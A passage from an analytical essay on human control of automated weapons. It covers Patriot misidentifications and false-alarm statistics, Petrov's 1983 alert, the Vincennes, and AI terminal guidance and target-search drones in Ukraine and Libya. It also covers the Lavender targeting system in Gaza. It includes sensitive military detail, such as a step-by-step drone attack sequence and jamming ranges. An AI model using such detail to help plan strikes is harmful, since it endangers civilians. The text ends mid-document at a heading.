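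The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed to a statistical problem behind both shootdowns. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile.

Suppose that the computer recognises every real missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. If it tracks 4,000 friendly flights and one missile, it will raise on average four false alarms and one true one. Four out of five missile warnings will then be wrong, even though the computer identifies 99.9 per cent of flights correctly.

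The general rule, for a computer that never misses a real missile, is:

share of alarms that are real = 1 ÷ (1 + 4,000 × error rate)

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms per real missile | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 20% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 36,000 | 0.11 | 90% |

These error rates are invented, but the actual results show the same effect. *Not by widgets alone* (2011), an earlier article by Hawley in Armed Forces Journal, reports that US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in the war. Nine were against missiles, and two destroyed friendly aircraft. Two wrongful shots in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, but they made up 18 per cent of all engagements.

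Other false alarms did not lead to a shot. The Register (2004) quotes the television reporter Robert Riggs describing how a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into a Patriot command post shouting "Don't shoot!" while officers were staring at their screens.

The 4,000-to-1 ratio is an average, so it cannot show whether a particular alarm was real. An alarm minutes after a known Iraqi launch was more likely to be real than one on a quiet night. The odds also depend on the type of threat. The board's summary counts nine ballistic missiles but mentions no actual Iraqi anti-radiation missile. If Iraq fired none at the Patriots, every warning of such a missile, including the one about the Tornado, was false, however accurate the computer was in general. The British inquiry similarly said that the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

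Crews also could not simply dismiss the alarms. In 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software let a Scud reach a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, where it killed 28 American soldiers. The ratio does show how much a crew needs a second piece of evidence before it fires.

### Hawley on supervising automatic weapons

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the army's chief of air defence artillery, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent months on the question and concluded that people are very bad at this kind of work. Attention fades when nothing happens, and a long run of correct results makes checking seem pointless. Operators who rarely run an engagement themselves also take longer to notice that something is wrong and to work out what to do.

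Automation often requires more training, because a supervisor has to know the system well enough to tell when it is wrong. After 1991, however, the army reduced both its crews' training and their level of experience. Its board of inquiry criticised training based on rote drills. Hawley also blamed designers for automating every function they could and leaving operators to supervise the result. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

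US air and missile defences had operated for about twenty years under a requirement of "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Hawley writes that decision-makers confidently declared the requirement met even when it meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. Rules based on the vaguer versions of the UN wording could be declared met just as easily.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. The army added a setting called Weapon Safe, under which operators must consent to each engagement, and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley welcomed these changes but found that training was still too short and that similar mistakes recurred in tests of new software. He does not want to abolish automatic mode, because a large salvo of missiles could overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot.

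Ding doubts that better operators would have made much difference in 2003, since they had so little time and information to overrule the computer. He puts more weight on how the army bought its software. Soldiers tried it only near the end of development, when it was too late to change the basic design. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or covered it in training. The IFF equipment had also performed poorly in many exercises.

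Ding is persuasive about where the errors began, but training still mattered. The British finding that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado suggests that a crew with practice in false alarms might have held fire. They would still have had to wait while they believed a missile was flying at them.

### Petrov's five missiles

Twenty years earlier, a Soviet officer had disbelieved a far more serious warning. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre of Oko, a satellite system for detecting American missile launches. Tension with the United States was high, and the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks before.

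A siren sounded and the word "launch" lit up on a large red screen. The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest", Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, and then reported a second, third, fourth and fifth missile. His job was to tell his commanders about an attack without delay, although no rule limited how long he could think first. He judged the warning false in less than five minutes.

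Petrov doubted the warning mainly because it showed only five missiles. He reasoned that an American surprise attack would have to destroy as much of the Soviet arsenal as possible, and that five missiles would only invite annihilation in return. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* adds that he knew the system had flaws. He said that colleagues watching for missiles with other equipment had detected none, though his instructions were to go by the computer. He also admitted that he was partly guessing. Sweeney (2022) recounts in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* that Petrov could relax only about 23 minutes later, when the missiles should have landed and nothing had happened. An investigation found that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a launch.

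*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, a later technical assessment, concludes that the Soviet and Russian network could probably detect a massive attack but was unreliable at detecting individual launches. This supports Petrov's suspicion of a warning that showed only a small attack.

The final command over any retaliation lay with people above Petrov, though popular versions of the story sometimes give it to him. The alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. His report could influence how they interpreted it, but nobody can know what they would have done if he had confirmed it. Much of what is known about that night comes from interviews he gave many years later.

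Petrov and the Patriot crews faced such different circumstances that their decisions do not show he was wise and they were foolish. He had several minutes to decide, while they had about one. The warning he saw looked wrong for a nuclear attack, whereas a single fast object diving towards a radar looks like an anti-radiation missile. If Petrov had dismissed a real attack, his country would have lost some minutes of warning, but if he had confirmed a false one, he might have helped to start a nuclear war. The Patriot crew risked their own lives by waiting and did not know that firing would kill two allied airmen.

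### The Vincennes, where the data were right

Distrusting the machine does not always prevent mistakes, because operators are sometimes wrong when the machine is right. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might, while the ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that it was climbing. They decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

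Official investigators blamed human error under stress. Ding traces part of the problem to the display, which showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to work that out during the battle by comparing readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had fought unsuccessfully in the 1970s to have the display show changes in altitude. Another reconstruction suggests that Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing. Crew members who looked up the old number would have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner.

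### What a useful check requires

A second source can expose a false warning only if it does not share the first source's error. In 1979 American warning computers reported 2,200 incoming Soviet missiles after someone had loaded data from a training tape. Radars and satellites did not depend on that tape, and their reports exposed the mistake. Agreement among people can be weaker evidence than it seems. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy in one place. Ramos, the platoon leader, authorised fire on the wrong location, and two of his own soldiers were wounded. He thinks that software able to flag contradictions might have helped, but wants a person to keep the decision. He also thinks autonomous weapons may work in structured airspace, which seems optimistic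 because White was flying along planned "airborne highways" in Iraq when a Patriot shot him down.

Extra time is useful when it brings new information. The Tornado was about to change course, so even a short delay could have let the Patriot crew correct their error. The Vincennes crew had roughly four times as long as the Patriot crew, but became more confident in their mistake. It is often easier to do a check at a calmer moment. After the Tornado's loss, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller just after take-off, and that the cockpit warn of every type of IFF failure. A pilot who knows that his IFF has failed can follow the procedures for flying without it.

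Training has to teach crews when to trust the system as well as when to doubt it. A general instruction to be sceptical might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the sailors on the Vincennes, who misread a correct altitude. Hawley recommends practice on difficult cases, so that operators learn which situations the software handles badly.

These problems recurred in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's data link and IFF had been failing for weeks, but the crew believed they were working. The captain had lost awareness of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. A Navy statement quoted by Janes cites a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates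 did not challenge the mistake strongly enough. After a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", the officer overseeing the battle for the carrier group did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

People are more likely to speak up if they expect their superiors to welcome it. Petrov's superiors praised him at first, then interrogated him repeatedly and reprimanded him for errors in his logbook. He believed that any of his fellow officers would have reported the alarm as a real attack.

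## Attack drones in Ukraine and Libya that can finish an attack without their operator

A drone pilot in Ukraine often has more time to study a target than the Patriot crews of 2003, who had about a minute to decide but could follow their target on a screen until they fired. The drone pilot often loses the video feed before the drone reaches the target. Engineers on both sides have therefore added onboard software that steers the drone over the last stretch without the pilot, and some drones now also carry software that searches for the target.

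### Why the radio link fails

Most strike drones at the Ukrainian front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small and cheap quadcopters that a pilot steers using a live video feed and crashes into the target. The video and steering commands travel by radio. A jammer transmits powerful noise on the same frequencies, which drowns out the pilot's signal.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and drone makers for its March 2025 study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. According to the study, Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, and use larger transmitters to disrupt wider areas. The portable jammers cut the pilot's link to the drone during the final approach, when the pilot most needs it. Ukrainian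 jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones too.

The link would fail fairly often even without an enemy. Hills and buildings block the signal as a drone descends. The video can also reach the pilot two or three seconds late, and in that time a truck at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres. The Hornet, a longer-range drone, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can point the antenna away from the satellite. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst in Ukraine's 413th regiment of unmanned systems, describes the problem in Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian account of an interview with Business Insider.

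The Russian and Ukrainian armies turned to fibre-optic cable to counter jamming before AI targeting began to spread, according to War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College. The cable unspools behind the drone and carries a signal that radio interference cannot block, so an operator can keep control until impact. But it adds weight, can snag, and limits the drone's range, so it is of little use for striking a supply road 150 kilometres away.

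### Terminal guidance, step by step

Terminal guidance is on-board software that steers a drone through the last stretch to its target. Drone makers told CSIS that one of the most widely used systems in Ukraine is the VGI-9, a module that fits onto an ordinary FPV drone. An attack with it goes roughly like this:

1. **Launch.** The pilot enters a PIN to unlock the targeting function and flies towards the front. Nobody has given a final command yet, and the pilot can turn back.
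2. **Crossing the jamming.** The screen shows how badly noise is drowning the signal. If the link is about to fail, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone comes out on the other side. The drone has no target at this stage, so a lost link wastes the drone but does not start an attack.
3. **Choosing.** The pilot searches the video, finds a tank and locks on to it. This is the final command, because the drone now needs no further human act to strike.
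4. **Tracking.** The software follows the chosen point from one video frame to the next and steers towards it. While the link holds, the pilot can still nudge the drone, for instance towards thinner armour, or steer it away if the system allows an override.
5. **Losing the link.** The drone continues. From this moment nobody can withdraw the command.
6. **Impact.** The drone hits what the pilot chose, or something close to it.

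A drone used this way is a semi-autonomous weapon, like the in-the-loop drone in the farming valley. The pilot can no longer react to anything that happens after the link fails.

The time between lock-on and impact has grown. Recognition software used to lock on from about 300 metres, but by early 2025 the average in combat was one kilometre, and two kilometres was possible in good conditions. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and a kilometre in 36. The extra 25 seconds give a family car much more time to pull up beside the target. A longer lock-on range makes a drone harder to jam, but it also lengthens the period in which no one may be able to stop it.

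Other firms sell similar equipment. The Fourth Law makes a module called the TFL-1, which uses machine vision to track a target after the operator selects it. According to the defence ministry, the terminal guidance on the LITAVR, a drone made by F-Drones, identifies the target as well as steering to it. "Identifying" could mean recognising a target the operator has already marked, or finding one. Product descriptions often leave this open, even though it determines whether the operator or the drone chooses the target.

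### Hit rates, and how many drones have the software

The reported gain from terminal guidance is large. If a drone hits with probability *p*, an army needs an average of 1 ÷ *p* drones per hit.

| Type of mission | Reported success rate | Drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot steers to the end | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Highly skilled pilot steers to the end | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| Software steers the final approach | 70–80% | 1.25–1.4 |

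The success rates come from CSIS, whose interviewees also said that one or two drones now did the work of eight or nine. That ratio is consistent with the success rates but doesn't independently confirm them, because the same community of soldiers and manufacturers supplied both figures. Nobody appears to have compared guided and unguided drones against matched targets, and units may well save the expensive modules for big, slow vehicles. A "hit" also means arriving within what operators call a reasonable radius, so a strike on a trench can count even if it misses the intended section. Still, even a much smaller gain would be worth having. Novices gain more than experts, whose success rate might roughly double. Soldiers can learn to use the guided drones in half an hour to a day.

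Few drones had such software when the study appeared. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about one for every 200 of the nearly two million drones of all kinds built that year. The share is less clear in 2026. Zhluktenko says many Ukrainian drones have a target lock. Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine’s defence AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (2026), a Reuters report from June, describes drones as still mostly flown by pilots. According to McAuliffe's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), there is no reliable count of autonomous drones, and they remain a small share. These statements can all be true, because a pilot can fly a drone for twenty minutes and hand over the last half-minute to software.

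### When the drone also searches

A drone that searches for a target needs a second kind of software. Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, says the drone compares its camera image with examples that people loaded beforehand, then adjusts its engines or control surfaces to fly at a match. He adds that the drone does not understand the situation as an operator would.

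There are two ways to use it. Another expert interviewed by UNN describes one in which the operator first guides the drone to the target's area. If the link then fails, the drone searches for the target on its own. The operator's final command is to fly the drone into that area with the search function on, and she can withdraw that command only while the link lasts. She may have seen a particular vehicle there a minute earlier, but the drone may pick a different one.

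In the other case, the crew has no link to the drone after take-off, as with the out-of-the-loop drone in the valley. The launch is then the final command, and the crew can't withdraw it.

ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, sells a module about the size of a bar of soap. The company says the module can recognise infantry, trucks, artillery, tanks, civilian cars and minivans, and lock on from a kilometre away. ZIR System told CSIS that it was working towards missions in which a drone finds and attacks targets within a set zone without communication. Whoever programs the mission decides whether a drone that can recognise minivans avoids them or attacks them.

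The Hornet can be hard to place in either group because accounts of it differ. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence-intelligence firm Janes, said in May 2026 that Ukraine could launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto Russian military targets as they found them. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, reports his remarks and adds that the system was trained on thousands of hours of battlefield footage. By that description, the Hornet selects targets and is an autonomous weapon. Zhluktenko describes it as using target lock, in which a person picks the target and the drone holds on to it if the satellite link drops. Both may be right about different missions. The difference could be a setting that no outsider can see, as with South Korea's sentry gun.

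Ukraine's "Spiderweb" attack of June 2025 came close to being an attack by drones with no link to their operators. Agents smuggled drones in trucks to the edges of Russian air bases, and Ukraine says the drones hit 41 aircraft. By its account, when some drones lost their signal, AI kept them on a preplanned route and their warheads detonated automatically on detecting a target. The planners knew the bases and what was on them, so they had made most of the decisions before the attack.

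The Russian drones that most concern analysts are the V2U and later models of the Shahed family, which Russia calls Geran. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed with a camera, an AI module and a radio control link to 19 June 2025. It reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U on the Pokrovsk front that October, and that in 2026 Russia unveiled the Geran-4, which uses machine vision to detect and strike targets.

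Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of all targets because most are camouflaged. He said his company's operators always command the strike, to protect civilians, and the other Ukrainian drone companies the reporter spoke to said the same. The companies were describing their own conduct. Matviyuk's accuracy figure is more credible than the usual marketing because it makes his product look worse, but it covers only the targets that the software misses. How often the software mistakes a tractor or an ambulance for a target matters more to civilians, and no maker has published that number.

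### The evidence for attacks that no person selected

Assessments changed quickly between 2025 and 2026. A March 2025 CSIS study found that true autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield in Ukraine. That June, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* judged that drones generally still needed an operator, for example to identify a target, and some communication with that operator. By April 2026, a CSIS researcher had concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone. Three sets of attacks are relevant to the question, and the claims about them rest on very different kinds of evidence.

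The earliest attack was the last to be made public. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told the magazine New Scientist about a test in mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. He said ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions with no connection to an operator and no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of this mode. By his account, pilots then flew other drones over the area and found that the strike had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, says his statements are the only evidence that such a weapon has killed soldiers. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) treats the test as unconfirmed.

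That caution is right, because the story comes from one named person in the arms industry, who told it two years after the event. The drones sent no video, so the later flight could show what was damaged but not how a quadcopter had chosen it. If the account is accurate, the launch was the final command, nobody could withdraw it, and the crew had set no limits on the targets, so the drones could have attacked any civilian in the area.

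Ukraine's defence ministry now forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages. But UNITED24 Media also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous AI weapons, so it is unclear how firm the rule is or what happens to a unit that breaks it.

Ukrainian technicians who took apart intercepted V2U drones found a computer powerful enough for AI software, but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone. Soldiers saw V2Us fly through heavy jamming, apparently choose targets, and move in groups using painted markings that other drones could recognise. Bondar (2026) drew on these findings in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* to judge that Russia had "likely" fielded such a weapon and was still using it despite civilian casualties. Bondar checked interviews with Ukrainian personnel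 against more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and consulted foreign specialists, but most of the people who have handled the wreckage work for Ukraine.

A missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone can recognise its own targets. A drone without a receiver might simply be flying to fixed coordinates, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish account of an investigation by The New York Times, points out. Data from a recovered computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin that sells for a few hundred dollars, makes the case stronger. Its unencrypted memory held pictures of terrain and code that showed which kinds of object, including propane tanks, the makers had trained the system to recognise and attack.

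That discovery helps explain an attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station, hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, Ukrainian officers and specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that people had sent the drone to that petrol station and that its software had then chosen what to hit there.

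This is the best-documented case so far, but the evidence is incomplete. Journalists from The New York Times saw two computers of this type in drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it had made the hardware. This shows what such drones can carry, but not what the software on the July drone was doing in its last seconds. Bondar called the deaths the first documented case of civilians killed by a Russian drone with such a system. In Rzeczpospolita's version, that claim depends on the findings holding up. Bondar's April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, so "first" must mean the first deaths that investigators have traced in this detail.

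The final command in Zaporizhzhia was the launch, and the crew had no way to withdraw it. When they gave it, they had already chosen a petrol station in an inhabited city as the target, and someone had trained the software to look for propane tanks. The drone malfunctioned when it failed to get round a building. A live link would not have changed the crew's choice of target. A pilot with a clear picture might have avoided the wall, but he would then have hit a propane tank at the station and might have killed more people. Whether the attack was error or misuse depends on what the crew believed about the station, since fuel can be a lawful target if an army relies on it and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.

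Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, warned that people would be living in the film *Terminator* within a few years, because machines were now deciding on strikes. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone a pre-programmed tool, trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. His description fits the evidence better, since the drone's makers chose everything it looked for.

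### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Long before these cases, many people believed that a drone in Libya had killed without an operator's command. This belief began with a few sentences in a long UN report.

In March 2020 Libya's Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, launched a counter-offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, who had besieged Tripoli for nearly a year. A UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported in March 2021 that combat drones, or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", had hunted down and "remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter of about seven kilograms that carries an explosive charge. The panel added that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

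The passage establishes that the Kargu-2 had reached Libya, which was the panel's main concern because supplying it would breach the embargo, but not that any Kargu-2 attacked in an autonomous mode. The key sentence uses "or" to join drones that pilots fly by remote control with munitions that might search for targets themselves, so it is unclear which kind attacked. The word "remotely" suggests that people were involved. The panel gave no date, place or victim for an autonomous attack, and did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. It also did not explain how it knew how the software was set, which wreckage alone would seldom reveal.

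The report attracted little notice for two months. In May 2021 the analyst Zachary Kallenborn asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists whether a flying killer robot had been used in Libya, and answered "quite possibly". He wrote that if anyone had died in an autonomous attack, it would probably be a historic first. New Scientist also used the word "may". Popular headlines then dropped these qualifications, and within days readers around the world were told that a drone had hunted down a human being without orders. The report gave no basis for "without orders", because even on the boldest reading, someone had programmed the munition and launched it at retreating soldiers.

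The manufacturer, STM, denied the story in June 2021, when its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an obvious interest in saying so, but it had been equally interested in making the drone sound advanced in its earlier advertising, which boasted of machine learning and on-board image processing. Nobody has since published a log, a video or a witness account that would settle the matter.

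The Libyan case is no longer always described as the first use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat, as it was in 2021. In 2026, Small Wars Journal wrote that the Chasiv Yar test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use. Such claims are hard to verify because they depend on what the software did in a few unobserved seconds, and a munition usually destroys its own computer when it works as intended.

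### Israel, Turkey and China

Israel has exported autonomous munitions for decades, starting with the Harpy, which homes in on radar signals. Its successor, the Harop, added a camera and a data link so that an operator can choose the target and break off the dive. This gave people more control than they had over the Harpy, because buyers wanted to attack targets that do not emit radar signals and needed a person to spot them. Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian forces in 2020. Turkey sells the Kargu and a winged munition called the Alpagu. It is also developing the Kızılelma, an uncrewed jet that shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile in a test in November 2025.

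Less is known about China. In 2019 the US defense secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese manufacturers were advertising drones capable of fully autonomous lethal strikes. The company Ziyan had promoted its Blowfish helicopter drones this way, but advertising is weak evidence of what a weapon can do. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that, among other things, no one can stop once they have started and that can learn beyond human expectations. Adding an off switch would be enough to exclude almost any real drone from that definition. Activists quoted by CNA in November 2026 said that drones able to strike independently had been used in some cases around the world but had not been widely deployed.

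### The argument against requiring a live link

Soldiers who favour autonomy object to any rule that a person must be able to intervene until impact and that the drone must abort if its link fails. They argue that the enemy could then defeat the drone by switching on a jammer. An army that obeyed the rule would need five or ten drones for each hit, while its opponent would need one or two. Each extra attempt costs money and gives the enemy another chance to find the pilots. Ukraine is especially vulnerable to this because it has fewer soldiers than Russia. It also hopes that one operator will eventually manage several drones at once.

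Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI research centre, told Reuters that Ukraine keeps a human in the loop on combat decisions, but that AI systems could eventually become faster than people, whose involvement would then slow decisions down. Each side also has to consider what the other will do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists races between rivals among the forces that amplify every other risk from AI, because competitors feel pressure to deploy systems before testing them properly.

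Jamming is a convincing argument for terminal guidance. Once a pilot has looked at a tank and chosen it, letting the drone finish the last kilometre gives up little control, and a drone that loses its link and drops at random could also be dangerous. But jamming in the final 300 metres does not justify letting software choose the target. To justify that, an army has to argue that its operators cannot get a usable picture at any point in the flight. This is sometimes true on long flights but seldom true near the front, where pilots can lock on from outside a portable jammer's range or control the drone through a cable.

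Supporters of restrictions argue that limits on area, time and target can replace the link to the operator, even on long flights. The Red Cross proposal and the UN draft rules both take this approach. The military argument is strongest against requiring every weapon to stay in contact with its operator, but neither of these main proposals would require that.

Limits on where a drone can attack and what it can target work better when fewer civilians fall within them. On a supply road where civilian lorries far outnumber military ones, even accurate software could pick many wrong targets, for the same reason that so many Patriot alarms could be false. Restricting the drone to tanks, or to a stretch of road that civilians have left, would help far more than a modest improvement in the software. The Spiderweb attack was close to an ideal case because its targets were bombers parked on Russian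 air bases. In Zaporizhzhia, the crew had tightly limited the area and apparently the type of target, but three civilians died because the area was a petrol station in a city.

Limits also have weaknesses that a live link would not have. A limit on area works only if the drone can determine its position, and jammers can disrupt satellite navigation as well as radio links. The expert who spoke to UNN warned that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians. Some Ukrainian drones now navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite maps, which reduces the danger but depends on recognisable terrain. The front line can also move between the planning of a mission and the drone's arrival.

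If camouflage causes a drone with a narrow description of a launcher to miss more than half of the launchers, a commander under pressure will be tempted to widen the description to "truck", or to "everything it sees", as in the Chasiv Yar test. The change takes a few seconds on a laptop and can't be seen from the outside of the drone.

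## Human approval of machine-made target lists in Gaza

After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military used decision-support software to help find targets in Gaza, which ordinary aircraft then hit with ordinary bombs. By all accounts, people approved the targets that were bombed, but there is dispute over what they knew and how closely they examined the targets.

Abraham (2024) reported in *Lavender* that an AI targeting program had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. The investigation appeared in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Its sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting tools during the war. The army rejects their account.

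### Buildings and people

While Lavender marked people, a second system, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), proposed buildings and other physical objects as targets. The Washington Post reported in December 2024, after its own investigation, that the Gospel searched intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military sites. It could detect tiny changes in years of pictures of the same field, which might mean someone had buried a launcher there. A former military leader said this cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

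According to +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory*, former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi said that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day in 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) cautions that these are rates at which targets were proposed and do not show an equal rise in air strikes.

The army used Lavender widely because its targeting policy had changed. In earlier wars, it would bomb only senior commanders in their homes. An officer had to gather evidence of a man's rank, find his house and establish that he was in it. Abraham reports that after 7 October the army extended this policy to every member of Hamas's military wing. The target list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands, most of whom Israel had not routinely tracked.

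### How Lavender scored people

Engineers gave Lavender data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software learned which characteristics those people shared and looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers set the score above which a person became a potential target.

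The Post's sources said that a person's score could rise if he was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changed his address or phone number. By late November 2023, the war had displaced 1.7 million people in Gaza, about three-quarters of the population, so a change of address no longer distinguished militants from other people, as it might in peacetime. Outsiders cannot tell whether the engineers adjusted for this. Human Rights Watch also warned about such indicators and noted that Lavender's exact inputs were not fully accessible.

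A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the "Hamas operatives" in its training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Training on these examples made the software more likely to mark other people who communicated like civilians as operatives.

The score needed to mark someone as a target also changed. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that superiors shouted for more targets, and that on days when there were too few, his unit attacked people with lower scores. The often-quoted figure of 37,000 was the highest number of people marked. B. said that with a lower threshold, the machine began to mark police officers and civil defence staff. A drone commander faces the same temptation to widen a target category from "launcher" to "truck".

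### The twenty-second check

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and judged that it was right about their links to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. According to Abraham's sources, the army then let officers adopt the lists without studying the underlying intelligence or asking why a score was high.

For alleged junior militants, the remaining check was whether the target was a man, which an officer could tell from a voice, since the army assumed that the armed groups had no women. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The check could catch the mistake if a Hamas member had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his son or brother. B. said that most of Lavender's errors were of this last kind.

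Officers then entered names into tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when a marked man entered his family home. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Before a strike, someone also had to estimate how many civilians it would kill.

### The army's account and later reporting

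The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) describe a much more careful process. In an account from June 2024, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) call Lavender a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. They say an analyst must examine each case independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The commander must weigh the expected civilian harm for each attack separately. The IDF also say that neither system may be the sole basis for choosing a target.

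The IDF also told The Guardian that it uses no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of an Israeli military AI centre. He described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He did not name Lavender, but three people told the Post that Lavender scored people in this way.

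*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) supports parts of both accounts. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, and 16 of them described databases such as Lavender as lists of suspects' phone numbers and addresses, which is close to the army's description. But at least eight officers said that checking varied from unit to unit. Some units confirmed a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. In other units, three officers said, a listing in Lavender was enough. The army replied that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

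The Post also found that vetting times varied, from three minutes to five hours per proposed target. At the start of the war, the army reduced the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. A soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked with none.

The army's and the officers' accounts conflict much less if the army is describing its rules and the officers are describing what they did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, rightly says that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems. Still, three news organisations heard accounts of very thin checks, and the army's statement of what analysts must do is weak evidence that they did it.

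### What the numbers can show

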